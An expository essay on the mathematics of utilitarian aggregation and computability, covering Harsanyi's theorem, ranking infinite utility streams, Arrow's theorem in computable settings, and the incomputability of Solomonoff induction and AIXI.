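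By the 1950s many economists had abandoned the utilitarian sum. John Harsanyi grants this at the start of *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), and notes that Abram Bergson had recommended replacing the sum with whatever function suits one's own value judgments. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem recovers the sum from assumptions that don't mention adding. It concerns lotteries, and in its modern form it assumes three things:

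- each individual i prefers whichever lottery has the greater expected value of some utility function uᵢ;
- society's preferences also have this form, for some function W;
- if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society (Pareto indifference).

It follows that W is a weighted sum plus a constant:

W(x) = c + w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

The version in *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds strong Pareto, the condition that society prefers one lottery to another if at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference. All the weights can then be positive.

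The proof has two steps. First, if two lotteries give every individual the same expected utility, nobody prefers either, so Pareto indifference requires society to value them equally. Society's value for a lottery therefore depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. Second, if a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each individual's expected utility for the toss is the average of their expected utilities for the two lotteries, weighted by the coin's probabilities. Society's value for the toss is the same weighted average of its values for the two lotteries. The rule that turns lists into social values must therefore preserve weighted averages, which only a weighted sum plus a constant does.

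Multiplying people's utilities together, for example, does not work. Suppose one lottery gives two people utilities of 4 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 4. The product is 0 for each lottery, but a fair coin toss between them gives each person an expected utility of 2, for a product of 4. A society that ranked options by this product would prefer the toss to both of its possible results, which no maximiser of expected utility can do. Ranking options by the utility of the worst-off person fails for the same reason, since each lottery scores 0 and the toss scores 2.

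According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, but several later authors proved his theorem correctly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the Pareto principle still lead to rules close to a weighted sum.

Critics have mostly attacked the second assumption. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a society with one indivisible good and two equal claimants may reasonably prefer to toss a coin, because the toss gives both a fair chance. A utilitarian can reply that a history includes whether anyone tossed a coin, so people's utility functions can take fairness into account. This reply saves the theorem only if people care about fair procedures.

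Amartya Sen and John Weymark questioned whether the theorem's sum is the one utilitarians want. Suppose two people are each indifferent between a well-being of 1 for certain and an even chance of 4 or 0. Their choices under risk then assign utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to well-being levels of 0, 1 and 4. With equal weights, the utilities sum to 2 both when one person has 4 and the other has 0, and when each has 1. The two outcomes therefore count as equally good, although the first contains twice as much well-being. The objection matters less to a preference utilitarian, who can reply that the utilities are supposed to represent people's preferences and do so here.

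*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the theorem implicitly assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, and that it fails if they don't. If a scheme will raise one neighbour's utility by 3 and lower the other's by 4, and each is 90 per cent sure of being the winner, each expects to gain 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 4 = 2.3, so both want the scheme. But the total falls by 1 whoever wins, so a utilitarian who adds utilities with equal weights would reject the scheme under any single world model. One response is to weaken the Pareto principle. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes work in which a weaker principle still requires society's probabilities to be weighted averages of individual ones.

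### The weights

Suppose that a village can pay for a swimming pool, a library or neither, and that only Clara and David are affected.

| | Pool | Library | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara's utility | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| David's utility | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Sum | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Sum with David's utilities doubled | 14 | 18 | 0 |

Doubling David's utilities reverses the verdict, as in the example of the birdwatcher and the road, but it doesn't change his choices, even between gambles. For example, he would give up a guaranteed pool for a gamble between the library and getting neither if the chance of the library were above 2/7. After doubling, the threshold is still 2/7, now calculated as 4/14. Harsanyi's theorem shows that society's ranking corresponds to some set of weights, but both rankings of the pool and the library satisfy its assumptions.

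*Measure of Morality* considers a further condition, impartiality, under which rearranging utilities among individuals makes no difference. This makes the weights equal. But swapping Clara's 10 with David's 2 is fair only if both numbers are already in the same unit, so the condition helps only after somebody has made the interpersonal comparison.

*Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) derives a different restriction by comparing groups. Under its extended Pareto property, if two separate groups each prefer one lottery to another, the combined group does too. With at least four individuals and some minimal agreement, each person has a positive weight that is the same in every group she joins, although it can depend on her preferences. A council and a parliament that both include David would have to give him the same weight, but these conditions don't determine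 how large it is.

### Ways to fix a common scale

Several methods use only information about preferences. The most direct is to score each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived this rule from axioms in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). Under this rule, the pool scores 1 + 2/7 ≈ 1.29 and the library scores 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so the library wins.

The result depends on which options we include. Suppose the village could also buy a telescope, worth 14 to David and nothing to Clara. David's utilities for the pool and the library shrink to 1/7 and 1/2, and the totals become 1.14 for the pool, 0.9 for the library and 1 for the telescope. The pool now wins because we added an option that nobody adopts. For a utilitarian who ranks whole histories, David's best option may be an imaginary paradise, and the better he thinks it is, the less his interest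 in libraries would count.

Another method divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how widely the utilities spread around their average. Extreme options have less influence, but the number of options matters. With the original three options, the library beats the pool. But if the architect offers the library in red or yellow brick, and neither person cares about the colour, the spread of David's utilities increases relative to Clara's and the pool wins. To avoid this, we need a principled way of counting or weighting possible histories.

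Both methods also assume that everyone has the same amount at stake. If Clara is mildly interested in swimming and David is desperate for somewhere warm to sit, their preferences are still given the same range or spread. One can defend this as equal treatment, like giving each person one vote, but it gives up the idea that stronger preferences count for more.

Harsanyi proposed an impartial observer who imagines having an equal chance of being each member of society, with that person's tastes and circumstances. If the observer maximises expected utility, she ranks options by average utility, which for a fixed population gives the same ranking as the sum. But she has to compare being Clara with a pool to being David with a library, so she already needs the common scale that the thought experiment was meant to provide. Harsanyi thought that all observers with enough psychological knowledge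 would agree on this scale, but if they don't, the ranking depends on who the observer is. John Rawls also objected to treating the choice as a gamble, and argued that people who didn't know their place in society would make the worst position as good as possible.

A third approach is to use a natural unit. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that questions of equality and distribution require comparisons between people, and makes them using Edgeworth's smallest noticeable increase in happiness. Unlike the observer's intuitions, this unit could in principle be measured. However, if Clara can distinguish twice as many steps between misery and delight as David can, she gets twice the weight, and it's not obvious that finer discrimination justifies this. The unit also suits hedonists better than preference utilitarians, because the dying man's wish for his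 children to prosper may be fulfilled after his death, when he can't notice any increase in happiness.

### Streams without end

If people or their successors never die out, the list of utilities never ends. Economists represent such a future as an infinite stream x₁, x₂, x₃, …, with one number for each generation. They usually assume that the previous problem is solved and the numbers are on a common scale.

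Two principles seem natural for a utilitarian comparing streams of utility, which list how well off each generation is. The first, finite anonymity, requires that rearranging the utilities of finitely many generations leaves a stream equally good. Henry Sidgwick held that the value of someone's happiness can't depend on when they live, and Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". The second principle, Pareto, applies when no generation is worse off in one stream than in another. The first stream is then better under strong Pareto if at least one generation is better off, under intermediate Pareto if infinitely many are, and under weak Pareto if all are.

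Anonymity has to be limited to rearrangements of finitely many generations because allowing every rearrangement would contradict strong Pareto. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … contains infinitely many 1s and 0s, so we can rearrange it into 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The two streams would then have to be equally good, but strong Pareto makes the new one better, since it is better for the second generation and worse for none.

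The streams 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … both have infinite sums. Finite anonymity doesn't make them equal, because turning one into the other takes infinitely many swaps. Pareto doesn't apply either, because half the generations prefer one stream and half prefer the other. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, lists three rules that go further than these two conditions.

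Under the overtaking rule, one stream is better than another if its running total eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. Here the first stream's lead alternates between 1 and 0, so neither stream is better. A more permissive version, which requires only that a stream not fall behind in the long run, ranks the first stream higher. The second rule compares long-run averages, which are both 1/2, so it doesn't rank either stream above the other.

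The third rule, the patient limit, counts each generation's utility β times as much as the previous one's, with β below 1, so any stream of utilities between 0 and 1 has a finite total. With β = 0.9, the first stream has a discounted total of 5.26 and the second 4.74. The patient limit ranks one stream above another if its discounted total is greater for every β close enough to 1. The first stream ranks higher because it has the same utilities one step earlier, which makes its total larger for any β below 1.

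Discounting at a fixed rate ranks all such streams, gives each a number, and makes some planning problems computable. But it violates finite anonymity. At 1 per cent a year, a person alive now counts as much as about 152 people in 500 years.

People also discount the future at different rates. If Clara's β is 0.5 and David's is 0.9, and they start with equal weights, then after five steps David's utility counts about 19 times as much as Clara's. A society that restored equal weights at that point might abandon its original plan. It can avoid this by making the reward at each step depend on the past as well as the current state. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives* shows that consistent aggregation requires such rewards.

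### Orderings that nobody can write down

Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete ordering of utility streams can satisfy finite anonymity, Pareto and continuity, which means roughly that tiny changes in utility never cause jumps in the ranking. Lars-Gunnar Svensson (1980) dropped continuity and showed that such an ordering exists. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra (2003) examined whether a numerical welfare function could satisfy finite anonymity and Pareto. *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (2009) examines whether an ordering like Svensson's can be explicitly described. All four papers assume finite anonymity.

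| Result | Possible utilities | Pareto | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svensson | From 0 to 1 | Strong | A complete ordering exists, given the axiom of choice |
| Basu and Mitra | Two or more levels | Strong | No numerical function represents such an ordering |
| Zame | From 0 to 1 | Weak | No such ordering is measurable |
| Zame | Only 0 and 1 | Strong | The same |
| Lauwers | Only 0 and 1 | Intermediate | Any such ordering yields a non-Ramsey set |

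Svensson starts with the comparisons that the two principles require. One stream is better than another if some finite rearrangement of it is nowhere worse and somewhere better. This leaves many pairs unranked, including the two alternating streams. Svensson then applies a lemma, proved by Edward Szpilrajn in 1930, that any ordering of this kind can be extended to a complete one. The lemma depends on the axiom of choice, under which every collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each, even if nobody can state a rule for picking.

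Basu and Mitra's theorem shows that W(h) cannot be a number. Their proof works even if every utility is 0 or 1. All the fractions between 0 and 1 can be put in a list. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the stream that gives generation n a 1 if the nth fraction is below p and a 0 otherwise, and let y(p) be the same stream with one extra 1. A numerical welfare function must give y(p) a higher number than x(p), so there is a gap between the two numbers. If q is greater than p, x(q) contains all the 1s of x(p) and infinitely many more. Finite anonymity lets us move the extra 1 in y(p) to one of those additional places without changing the stream's value, and x(q) is still better. The gap for q therefore lies above the gap for p. Each gap contains a different fraction, so there would have to be as many fractions as real numbers, which is false.

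No numerical welfare function preserves the overtaking rule's ranking either, as Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) prove in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*.

An agent could still use an ordering without numbers to choose between two certain futures. Zame's theorems concern whether we can have one. Suppose each generation's utility is 0 or 1, and we generate two streams, A and B, by tossing a fair coin for each generation. If the ordering were measurable, there would be a probability that A is better than B. Rearranging finitely many generations in either stream doesn't affect whether A is better, so by a theorem of probability theory, this probability is 0 or 1. By symmetry, B is better than A with the same probability. They can't both be 1, so both are 0, and almost all pairs are ties. There must then be some stream z that ties with almost every other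 stream. Now take a random stream and change the first generation's utility to the other value. The new stream is just as random, so both versions almost certainly tie with z and hence with each other. But by strong Pareto, one of them is better, so the ordering can't be measurable.

Measurability matters because proving that non-measurable sets exist requires some form of the axiom of choice. In 1970 Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. It satisfies the usual Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and dependent choice, a weaker form of the axiom of choice that allows an endless sequence of choices, each depending on the last. Zame says that these axioms suffice for nearly all of formal economics and classical analysis. They are not enough to prove or disprove that a complete ordering satisfying both principles exists.

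Lauwers reaches a similar conclusion with different mathematics. A set of whole numbers n₁, n₂, n₃, … divides time into blocks. One stream gives 1 to the odd-numbered blocks, and a second gives 1 to the even-numbered blocks. The set of all whole numbers produces our two alternating streams. We colour a set red if the second stream is better and blue otherwise. Lauwers shows that every infinite set contains an infinite subset of the opposite colour. The red sets therefore form a non-Ramsey set, and no such set exists in Solovay's model.

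One of these results, Zame's first theorem, has needed correction. Zame claimed that, in a certain technical sense, any ordering satisfying finite anonymity leaves almost all pairs without a strict ranking. In a correction with the same title as his paper, Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample, a complete ordering that satisfies both principles and strictly ranks almost all pairs. Zame had assumed that two sets that are negligible from the inside must have a negligible union, which can fail for non-measurable sets. His other proofs use this assumption only for measurable sets, so they remain valid. Dubey and Laguzzi (2023), in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets*, extend this work to a third kind of irregular set, those without the Baire property. According to Greinecker and Nielsen, the Baire property version avoids a strong additional assumption about infinite sets that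 Solovay's model requires.

Zame's last theorem is the most important for formal specification. He calls an ordering definable if a formula of set theory picks it out, possibly with a real number and some infinite ordinal numbers as parameters. He proves that even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can prove of any definable ordering that it is complete and satisfies both principles. A specification is a finite text, so it can describe only definable orderings. Some formula might pick out a suitable ordering under extra axioms, but nobody can prove this from the standard axioms. Lauwers writes that we know such an ordering exists but will never find it.

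One way around these theorems is to rank only the streams that a program can generate. The theorems concern the set of all streams, most of which are not computable. There are only countably many programs, so we could list them and rank the unranked pairs one by one, keeping each ranking consistent with the earlier ones. This defines a complete ordering of the computable streams, which can be represented by numbers. But how it ranks those pairs depends on the order of the list, much as the Solomonoff prior depends on a programming language, and finding these rankings would still require answers to undecidable questions. The restriction also excludes almost every history of a world in which a fair coin is tossed forever.

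### What partial orderings decide

A utilitarian could instead give up completeness. If two acts lead to streams that differ in only finitely many generations, one can add up the differences. If one act takes 5 from the present generation and gives 1 to each of the next ten, it is better by 5, however long the future lasts. The overtaking rule can also rank many streams that differ forever. For example, 1, 0, 1, 0, … is better than a constant 0.4, because its lead grows by an average of 0.1 per generation. Oesterheld's suggestion of subtracting one infinite series from another is a similar approach.

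Other pairs of futures remain unranked. If one future is 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, … and the other swaps the 0s and 1s, the difference between their running totals goes 1, 0, −1, 0 and then repeats, so neither stays ahead. The rule "choose the best act" then has to become "choose an act that no other act beats", and several acts may satisfy it.

These rules also depend on the order in which we count people. Generations can be ordered by birth, but people scattered through infinite space have no natural order. Suppose that, in one order, half the people get 1 and half get 0. The average is 0.5, which is better than giving everyone 0.4. If we list the same people so that one person with 1 follows every nine with 0, the average falls to 0.1, and giving everyone 0.4 is better.

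A free ultrafilter can make an incomplete rule complete. It is a collection of sets of whole numbers that count as "large". For every set of whole numbers, it contains either that set or its complement. It also contains the overlap of any two of its members, and it contains no finite set. Lauwers uses it to rank one stream at least as high as another if its running total is at least as great at a large set of times. The first alternating stream is ahead at odd times and level at even times, so it is better if the odd numbers count as large and equally good if the even numbers do. Nothing about the two futures determines which set counts as large, and nobody can explicitly construct a free ultrafilter. Some proposals use hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities, but the standard construction of these also relies on a free ultrafilter.

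Pivato and Fleurbaey's survey *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (2024) describes core preference relations, which any relation with certain desirable properties must agree with. A core relation is probably the safest thing to specify, since an agent can act on its rankings without choosing between the more ambitious rules.

### A computable ranking and its dictator

Someone who doubts every method of comparing utilities might use only people's rankings. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem (1951) is about rules that combine these into a ranking for society. Suppose a rule satisfies unanimity, meaning that society prefers one alternative to another if everyone does, and independence, meaning that society's preference between two alternatives depends only on how individuals rank those two. If there are at least three alternatives and finitely many people, who may rank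 the alternatives in any order, then one person must be a dictator, whose strict preferences society always shares.

Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result does not hold for infinite societies. A free ultrafilter classifies some sets of people as large, but never a set containing just one person. Society can prefer x to y whenever the people who prefer x form a large set, so no one is a dictator. In *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability* (1997), Mihara asks whether anyone could carry out such a rule.

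Mihara numbers the individuals 0, 1, 2, … and considers only groups whose membership a program can decide. For two alternatives x and y, three such programs identify those who prefer x, those who prefer y and those who are indifferent. His condition, pairwise computability, requires that for each pair of alternatives some algorithm can take these three programs as input and determine whether society prefers x. The algorithm can differ from pair to pair, and it may do anything if its input isn't a valid description of people's preferences. Even so, every rule that satisfies unanimity, independence and pairwise computability has a dictator.

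The proof shows that an algorithm for computing a rule without a dictator would solve the halting problem. Under such a rule, society adopts any preference shared by all but finitely many individuals. Take any program, and suppose that individual number u prefers x if the program stops within u steps, and y otherwise. Each individual's preference can be found by running the program for u steps. If the program eventually stops, all but finitely many individuals prefer x, so society prefers x. If it never stops, everyone prefers y, so society prefers y. An algorithm that determined society's preference would therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. If there is a dictator, say individual 7, society's preference can be computed, because it is whatever individual 7 prefers.

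The infinite society can be built from a few people. In Mihara's example, a drug agency consults a few experts about a new medicine whose effects are uncertain. Each expert says what they would prefer in each of infinitely many possible states of the world, and each pair of an expert and a state counts as one individual. A dictator is then a single pair, and that expert's preferences for that state override all the experts' preferences for every other state.

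Alain Lewis had already studied Arrow's theorem in a computable setting, but Mihara observes that the "dictator" in Lewis's result can differ from one set of preferences to the next. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2023) surveys both Lewis's and Mihara's approaches. In later work, Mihara gives a concrete rule without a dictator and shows how to compute it with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain questions no algorithm can. Removing the dictator doesn't ensure equal treatment. In another 1997 paper, Mihara proves that in infinite societies with a rich enough range of possible preferences, unanimity and independence conflict with anonymity.

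Mihara's theorem doesn't apply to a utilitarian sum, because the sum uses the strength of preferences and so violates independence. But the halting problem can still make the sum incomputable, for example if people benefit only if a program eventually stops. With infinitely many people, this can happen even if each person's utility is easy to compute, such as when person u gains one unit if the program stops at exactly step u. If only the first million people could benefit, a computer would need to run the program for at most a million steps.

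## Predicting consequences

The sum can be incomputable even for one person with one simple preference, if what she cares about could happen at any time in an endless future. Suppose an agent must choose between two acts. Act A starts a program on a computer that never runs out of memory, and the resulting history is worth 1 if the program ever stops and 0 if it doesn't. Act B is worth 1/2 for certain. A is better exactly when the program stops, so a general method for finding the better act would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. No such method exists even though the agent knows the program, the laws of its world and the utility function, and nothing happens by chance.

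The agent could run the program before deciding. If A is better, the agent will eventually find out, but if B is better, it will wait forever. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) calls this a one-sided solution, which eventually confirms every "yes" but never a "no".

Turing proved that no single method can solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. For many programs, though, the answer is obvious. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) regards the halting problem as a fundamental limitation of artificial agents. The limitation also applies to human agents, unless they can do something that no Turing machine can.

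### Worlds that contain computers

The example needs a world with room for a computer of unlimited size, but its laws can be very simple. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton with an endless row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a 0 becomes 1 if its right-hand neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, explains how to translate any Turing machine into a starting row that makes the automaton carry out the machine's calculation. Oesterheld's cellular systems therefore include worlds with undecidable choices.

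*Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) showed that predicting even a single moving particle can be undecidable. *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) compares Moore's set-up to a pinball machine. The endless digits of the ball's starting position encode the data, the bumpers shift those digits as a Turing machine moves along its tape, and the ball leaves the pinball machine only if the calculation ends. If someone wins a prize when the ball comes out, no general method can determine which arrangements of bumpers will benefit her.

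Such proofs require something infinite, such as an endless row of cells or a position with infinitely many digits. A deterministic world of 100 two-state cells has only 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so it must return to an earlier state within 2¹⁰⁰ steps and then repeat. Simulating that many steps is enough to determine its entire future, but at a billion steps per second it would take about 40 trillion years.

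Physicists disagree about how much undecidability matters in practice. David Wolpert told Quanta Magazine that the results are profound but have no implications for humans, who only deal with finite systems. Moore considers it solipsistic to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite, and other researchers point out that scientists need infinite models, such as a continuous ocean, to understand finite things. How much undecidability matters to a utilitarian depends partly on whether the future is endless. A finite future would remove the undecidability, but a calculation that took 40 trillion years would still be useless to the agent.

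### A finite horizon

An agent can avoid the problem by counting only consequences up to some horizon. With a horizon of a million steps, it runs the program for that long and chooses A if the program has stopped. However, it then treats a program that would stop one step later as one that never stops.

Simulation takes fairly little computation if the laws are local and deterministic. In a one-dimensional automaton where each cell depends on itself and its two neighbours, finding one cell's state after t steps takes t² updates, or a million for 1,000 steps. In three dimensions, if each cell depends on the 27 cells in the block around it, it takes about 2t⁴ updates, or two trillion for 1,000 steps. According to *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*, the computation required in d dimensions grows as t^(d+1), which is polynomial in t.

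Predicting Rule 110 probably requires simulating most of its steps in sequence, although extra processors could update all the cells at once within each step. The problem is P-complete, meaning that it is among the problems in P that are hardest to speed up by using many processors at once. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) concludes that every step has to be simulated in sequence, but this relies on the common but unproved belief that some problems in P resist such speed-ups.

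Short-term prediction of a cellular automaton takes polynomial time, but with no limit on the horizon, questions about what it will ever reach are undecidable for some rules, as *Freezing, Bounded-Change and Convergent Cellular Automata* (2019) explains. Jarkko Kari proved a broader result about the limit set, which contains the states that can still occur after arbitrarily many steps. As *Rice's theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata* (2021) recounts, for every non-trivial property of limit sets, no algorithm can decide whether a given rule's limit set has it. Nor can an algorithm decide whether a rule is nilpotent, which means that every starting state leads to the same uniform state.

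A few questions are easier. *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata* (2010) notes that an algorithm can decide whether every state of a one-dimensional automaton has a predecessor, but that no algorithm can do this in higher dimensions. However, utilitarians are unlikely to care about this property.

Kari's theorem applies to methods that must work for every possible rule, whereas a utilitarian compares acts under one set of laws. Rule 110 is the more relevant example because its rule is fixed and only the starting row varies. Wolfram conjectures in *A New Kind of Science* that almost any non-trivial question about the infinite future of a complex-looking system is undecidable.

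### Discounting and the margin of error

Discounting lets an agent count the whole future and still stop calculating. Suppose that welfare at each step lies between 0 and 1, and that each step counts β times as much as the one before. Everything after the first k steps can then add at most

βᵏ + βᵏ⁺¹ + βᵏ⁺² + … = βᵏ / (1 − β)

With β = 0.99, this is just under 0.01 when k is 917. The agent can therefore simulate each act for 917 steps and choose the one with the highest total so far. The steps it ignores add between 0 and 0.01 to any act's total, so no other act can be better by more than 0.01. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves a more general version, which also covers worlds with chance events, as long as the agent knows the world's computable laws and the world never ends.

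The number of steps depends heavily on β. With β = 0.999, reaching the same margin takes 11,508 steps. In the patient limit, where β approaches 1, no number of steps is always enough.

A utilitarian who shares Sidgwick's and Ramsey's objection to discounting could still accept the same numbers for another reason, such as a constant 1 per cent chance at each step that all welfare will end. The calculation would then depend on an empirical claim about that risk.

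Without the margin of error, comparing two acts can be undecidable even with discounting. Suppose act A now produces a welfare of 1 at the step when the program stops, and act C produces nothing. A is worth 0.99ⁿ if the program stops after n steps and 0 if it never stops. A is therefore strictly better than C exactly when the program stops, and no algorithm can decide this for every program. The choice is still easy, because A is never worse than C.

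Choosing the better of two acts is also undecidable when their utilities depend on two programs. Suppose act A has utility 1 if program P stops, act B has utility 1 if program Q stops, and each has utility 0 otherwise. If a method always output the better act, we could write P and Q so that both run this method on the texts of P and Q. P stops if the output is B and otherwise runs forever, while Q stops if the output is A and otherwise runs forever. The method therefore always outputs the act with utility 0 when the other has utility 1, which contradicts the assumption that it outputs the better act.

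A method that only has to be accurate to within 0.01 can handle this case by simulating 917 steps and then answering. P and Q have to repeat its work before either can stop, and by then the payment is worth less than 0.0001.

### Learning the laws of the world

These methods assume that the agent knows how its world works. An agent that has to learn this needs a way of getting from observations to probabilities, and the most general proposal is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It starts with the Solomonoff prior over programs and discards every program whose output conflicts with the observations. The probability of first observing a string of digits x is

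M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−|p|)

where p runs over the programs whose output begins with x, and |p| is the program's length in bits. This is the chance that a computer will print x first if we choose each bit of its program by tossing a coin.

Suppose we have observed 0101 and only two programs produce it. A 10-bit program alternates 0 and 1 forever, and a 12-bit program prints 0101 and then only 1s. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the next digit is 0 with probability 4/5. If the next digit is 0, only the shorter program remains.

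*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives a related definition that averages over probabilistic laws instead of programs. A law whose shortest description has K bits gets weight 2^(−K). For predicting sequences, the two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

If a computable probabilistic law generates the data, the predictions of Solomonoff induction converge to the correct probabilities, a result restated in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). If someone who knew the law would make E mistakes, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a term of order √E.

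No program can compute Solomonoff induction. If one could, we could use it to generate a binary sequence in which each digit is the one to which Solomonoff induction assigns the lower probability, given the digits before it. Solomonoff induction learns to predict any sequence that a program can generate, so it would have to learn this one. But it would never give the correct next digit a probability above 1/2, so it could not learn the sequence.

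One can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding the weight of each one that prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how close it is, because a program that hasn't printed x yet may still do so later.

### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff induction with the choice of acts. His theoretical agent, AIXI, repeatedly performs an act and receives an observation and a reward. It gives every possible world ν a prior weight w_ν, which is higher for simpler worlds, and predicts what will follow a sequence of acts a with the mixture

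ξ(e | a) = Σ_ν w_ν × ν(e | a)

where e is a sequence of observations and rewards. AIXI then considers every possible course of future acts and observations, takes the average over what it might observe and the maximum over what it might do, and performs the first act of the best plan.

A utilitarian could use ξ for the probabilities in the choice formula. The rewards are less suitable because the agent receives them through its senses, and it mostly doesn't perceive other people's welfare. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows any continuous utility function in place of the rewards, but someone would still have to define welfare in terms of what the agent observes or what its hypotheses imply, as Hibbard tried to do.

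AIXI is incomputable too. Leike and Hutter suppose that some program carries out its policy, and imagine a world that gives a reward of 0 while the agent follows this policy and 1 forever after it first deviates. This world is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight, perhaps one in a million. As AIXI keeps getting 0, it learns to expect almost nothing from its current policy. Once it expects less than a millionth, deviating has the higher expected value, so AIXI would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program carries out AIXI's policy.

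Incomputability comes in degrees. A quantity is limit computable if some program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the correct one, even if it never indicates that it has settled. The choice between A and B at the start is limit computable, because a program can answer "B" while it runs the program in question and switch to "A" if that program stops. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, since ordinary machines can't approximate anything beyond that. Their main results for an endless, discounted future are given below, where a halting oracle is an imaginary device that solves the halting problem.

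| Agent | Exactly best act | Act within a margin ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a computable world that never ends | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, revised definition | Not computable, but limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable |
| AIXI, original definition | Not limit computable for some programming languages | Not limit computable for some programming languages |

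Hutter's original definition of value for AIXI counts rewards only in histories that continue for ever. Suppose one act gives a reward of 1, after which the world ends, and another gives a reward of 0.01, after which the world continues for ever with no further reward. The original AIXI chooses the second act. The revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, so the agent sensibly chooses the first act. The revised value is also easier to compute.

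Neither definition quite suits a utilitarian. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that researchers usually interpret the end of AIXI's observations as its death. The revised definition gives no value to anything that happens afterwards, but the dying man's children may live long after his last observation. The paper proposes treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, which also makes the value easier to compute than under the original definition. However, its formula is pessimistic about the unknown part, and the paper grants that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

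Limit computability is a weak guarantee, because the agent has to act before it knows whether its answer has settled. A short horizon doesn't solve this, because it limits the number of time steps but not the calculation needed to predict each one. For one choice of programming language, Leike and Hutter construct a prior that gives four times as much weight to a special world as to all the usual hypotheses together. In this world, one act gives a reward of 1/2, while the other gives 1 if a certain program halts and otherwise ends the world. The better act is ahead by at least 1/8, so an agent that always comes within 1/9 of the best would solve the halting problem, even with a finite lifetime.

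### Priors that prevent learning

AIXI's prior also depends on the choice of programming language. In pure prediction, changing the language adds only a limited number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that no such guarantee holds for an agent that acts.

Their "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy. The prior gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but where every reward after a deviation is 0. Suppose this world has a probability of 0.99, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Deviating is then worth at most 0.01, so the agent will follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It never discovers its mistake, because the dogmatic world and the normal one look identical until it deviates. If the policy predicts only every third digit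 of a binary sequence correctly, AIXI will do worse than an agent that guesses at random.

One might require the language to be natural, meaning that it needs few bits to imitate other standard languages. But this would not exclude the dogmatic language for a margin of 0.01, which needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the standard one. The requirement also assumes that we have already chosen a standard. One attempt to find a natural language looked for a stable distribution over all languages, based on how easily each imitates the others, and found that none exists.

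Another bad prior makes AIXI indifferent. For any finite lifetime, there is a language in which the agent's acts have no effect on its expected observations, so every policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter consider both languages unnatural. Their results show that calling AIXI's choices optimal means little until someone justifies the prior, but not that AIXI would behave badly with an ordinary language.

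Exploration can help, because an agent that explores enough will eventually test the threat in the dogmatic prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one method, Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. For a utilitarian, though, exploration means experimenting on the people whose welfare is at stake. BayesExp, an agent with a guarantee of good average performance in the long run, has to try acts it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It could also meet its guarantee by entering an inescapable trap, since the guarantee only requires it to do as well as it still can, even if no good outcome remains.

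### A version that finishes

Hutter also designed a computable variant, AIXItl, which he describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an act and an estimate of its value. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate the expected value. For each decision, it runs all the remaining programs and performs the act with the highest estimate.

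The resulting agent is at least as good as every program it keeps, judged by the values those programs can justify. But each decision takes about 2ˡ × t steps. With l = 100 and one millisecond per program, a decision takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ years on a single processor. The search for proofs takes even longer, since a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. AIXItl can also miss a program that acts well if the value of its actions can't be proved.

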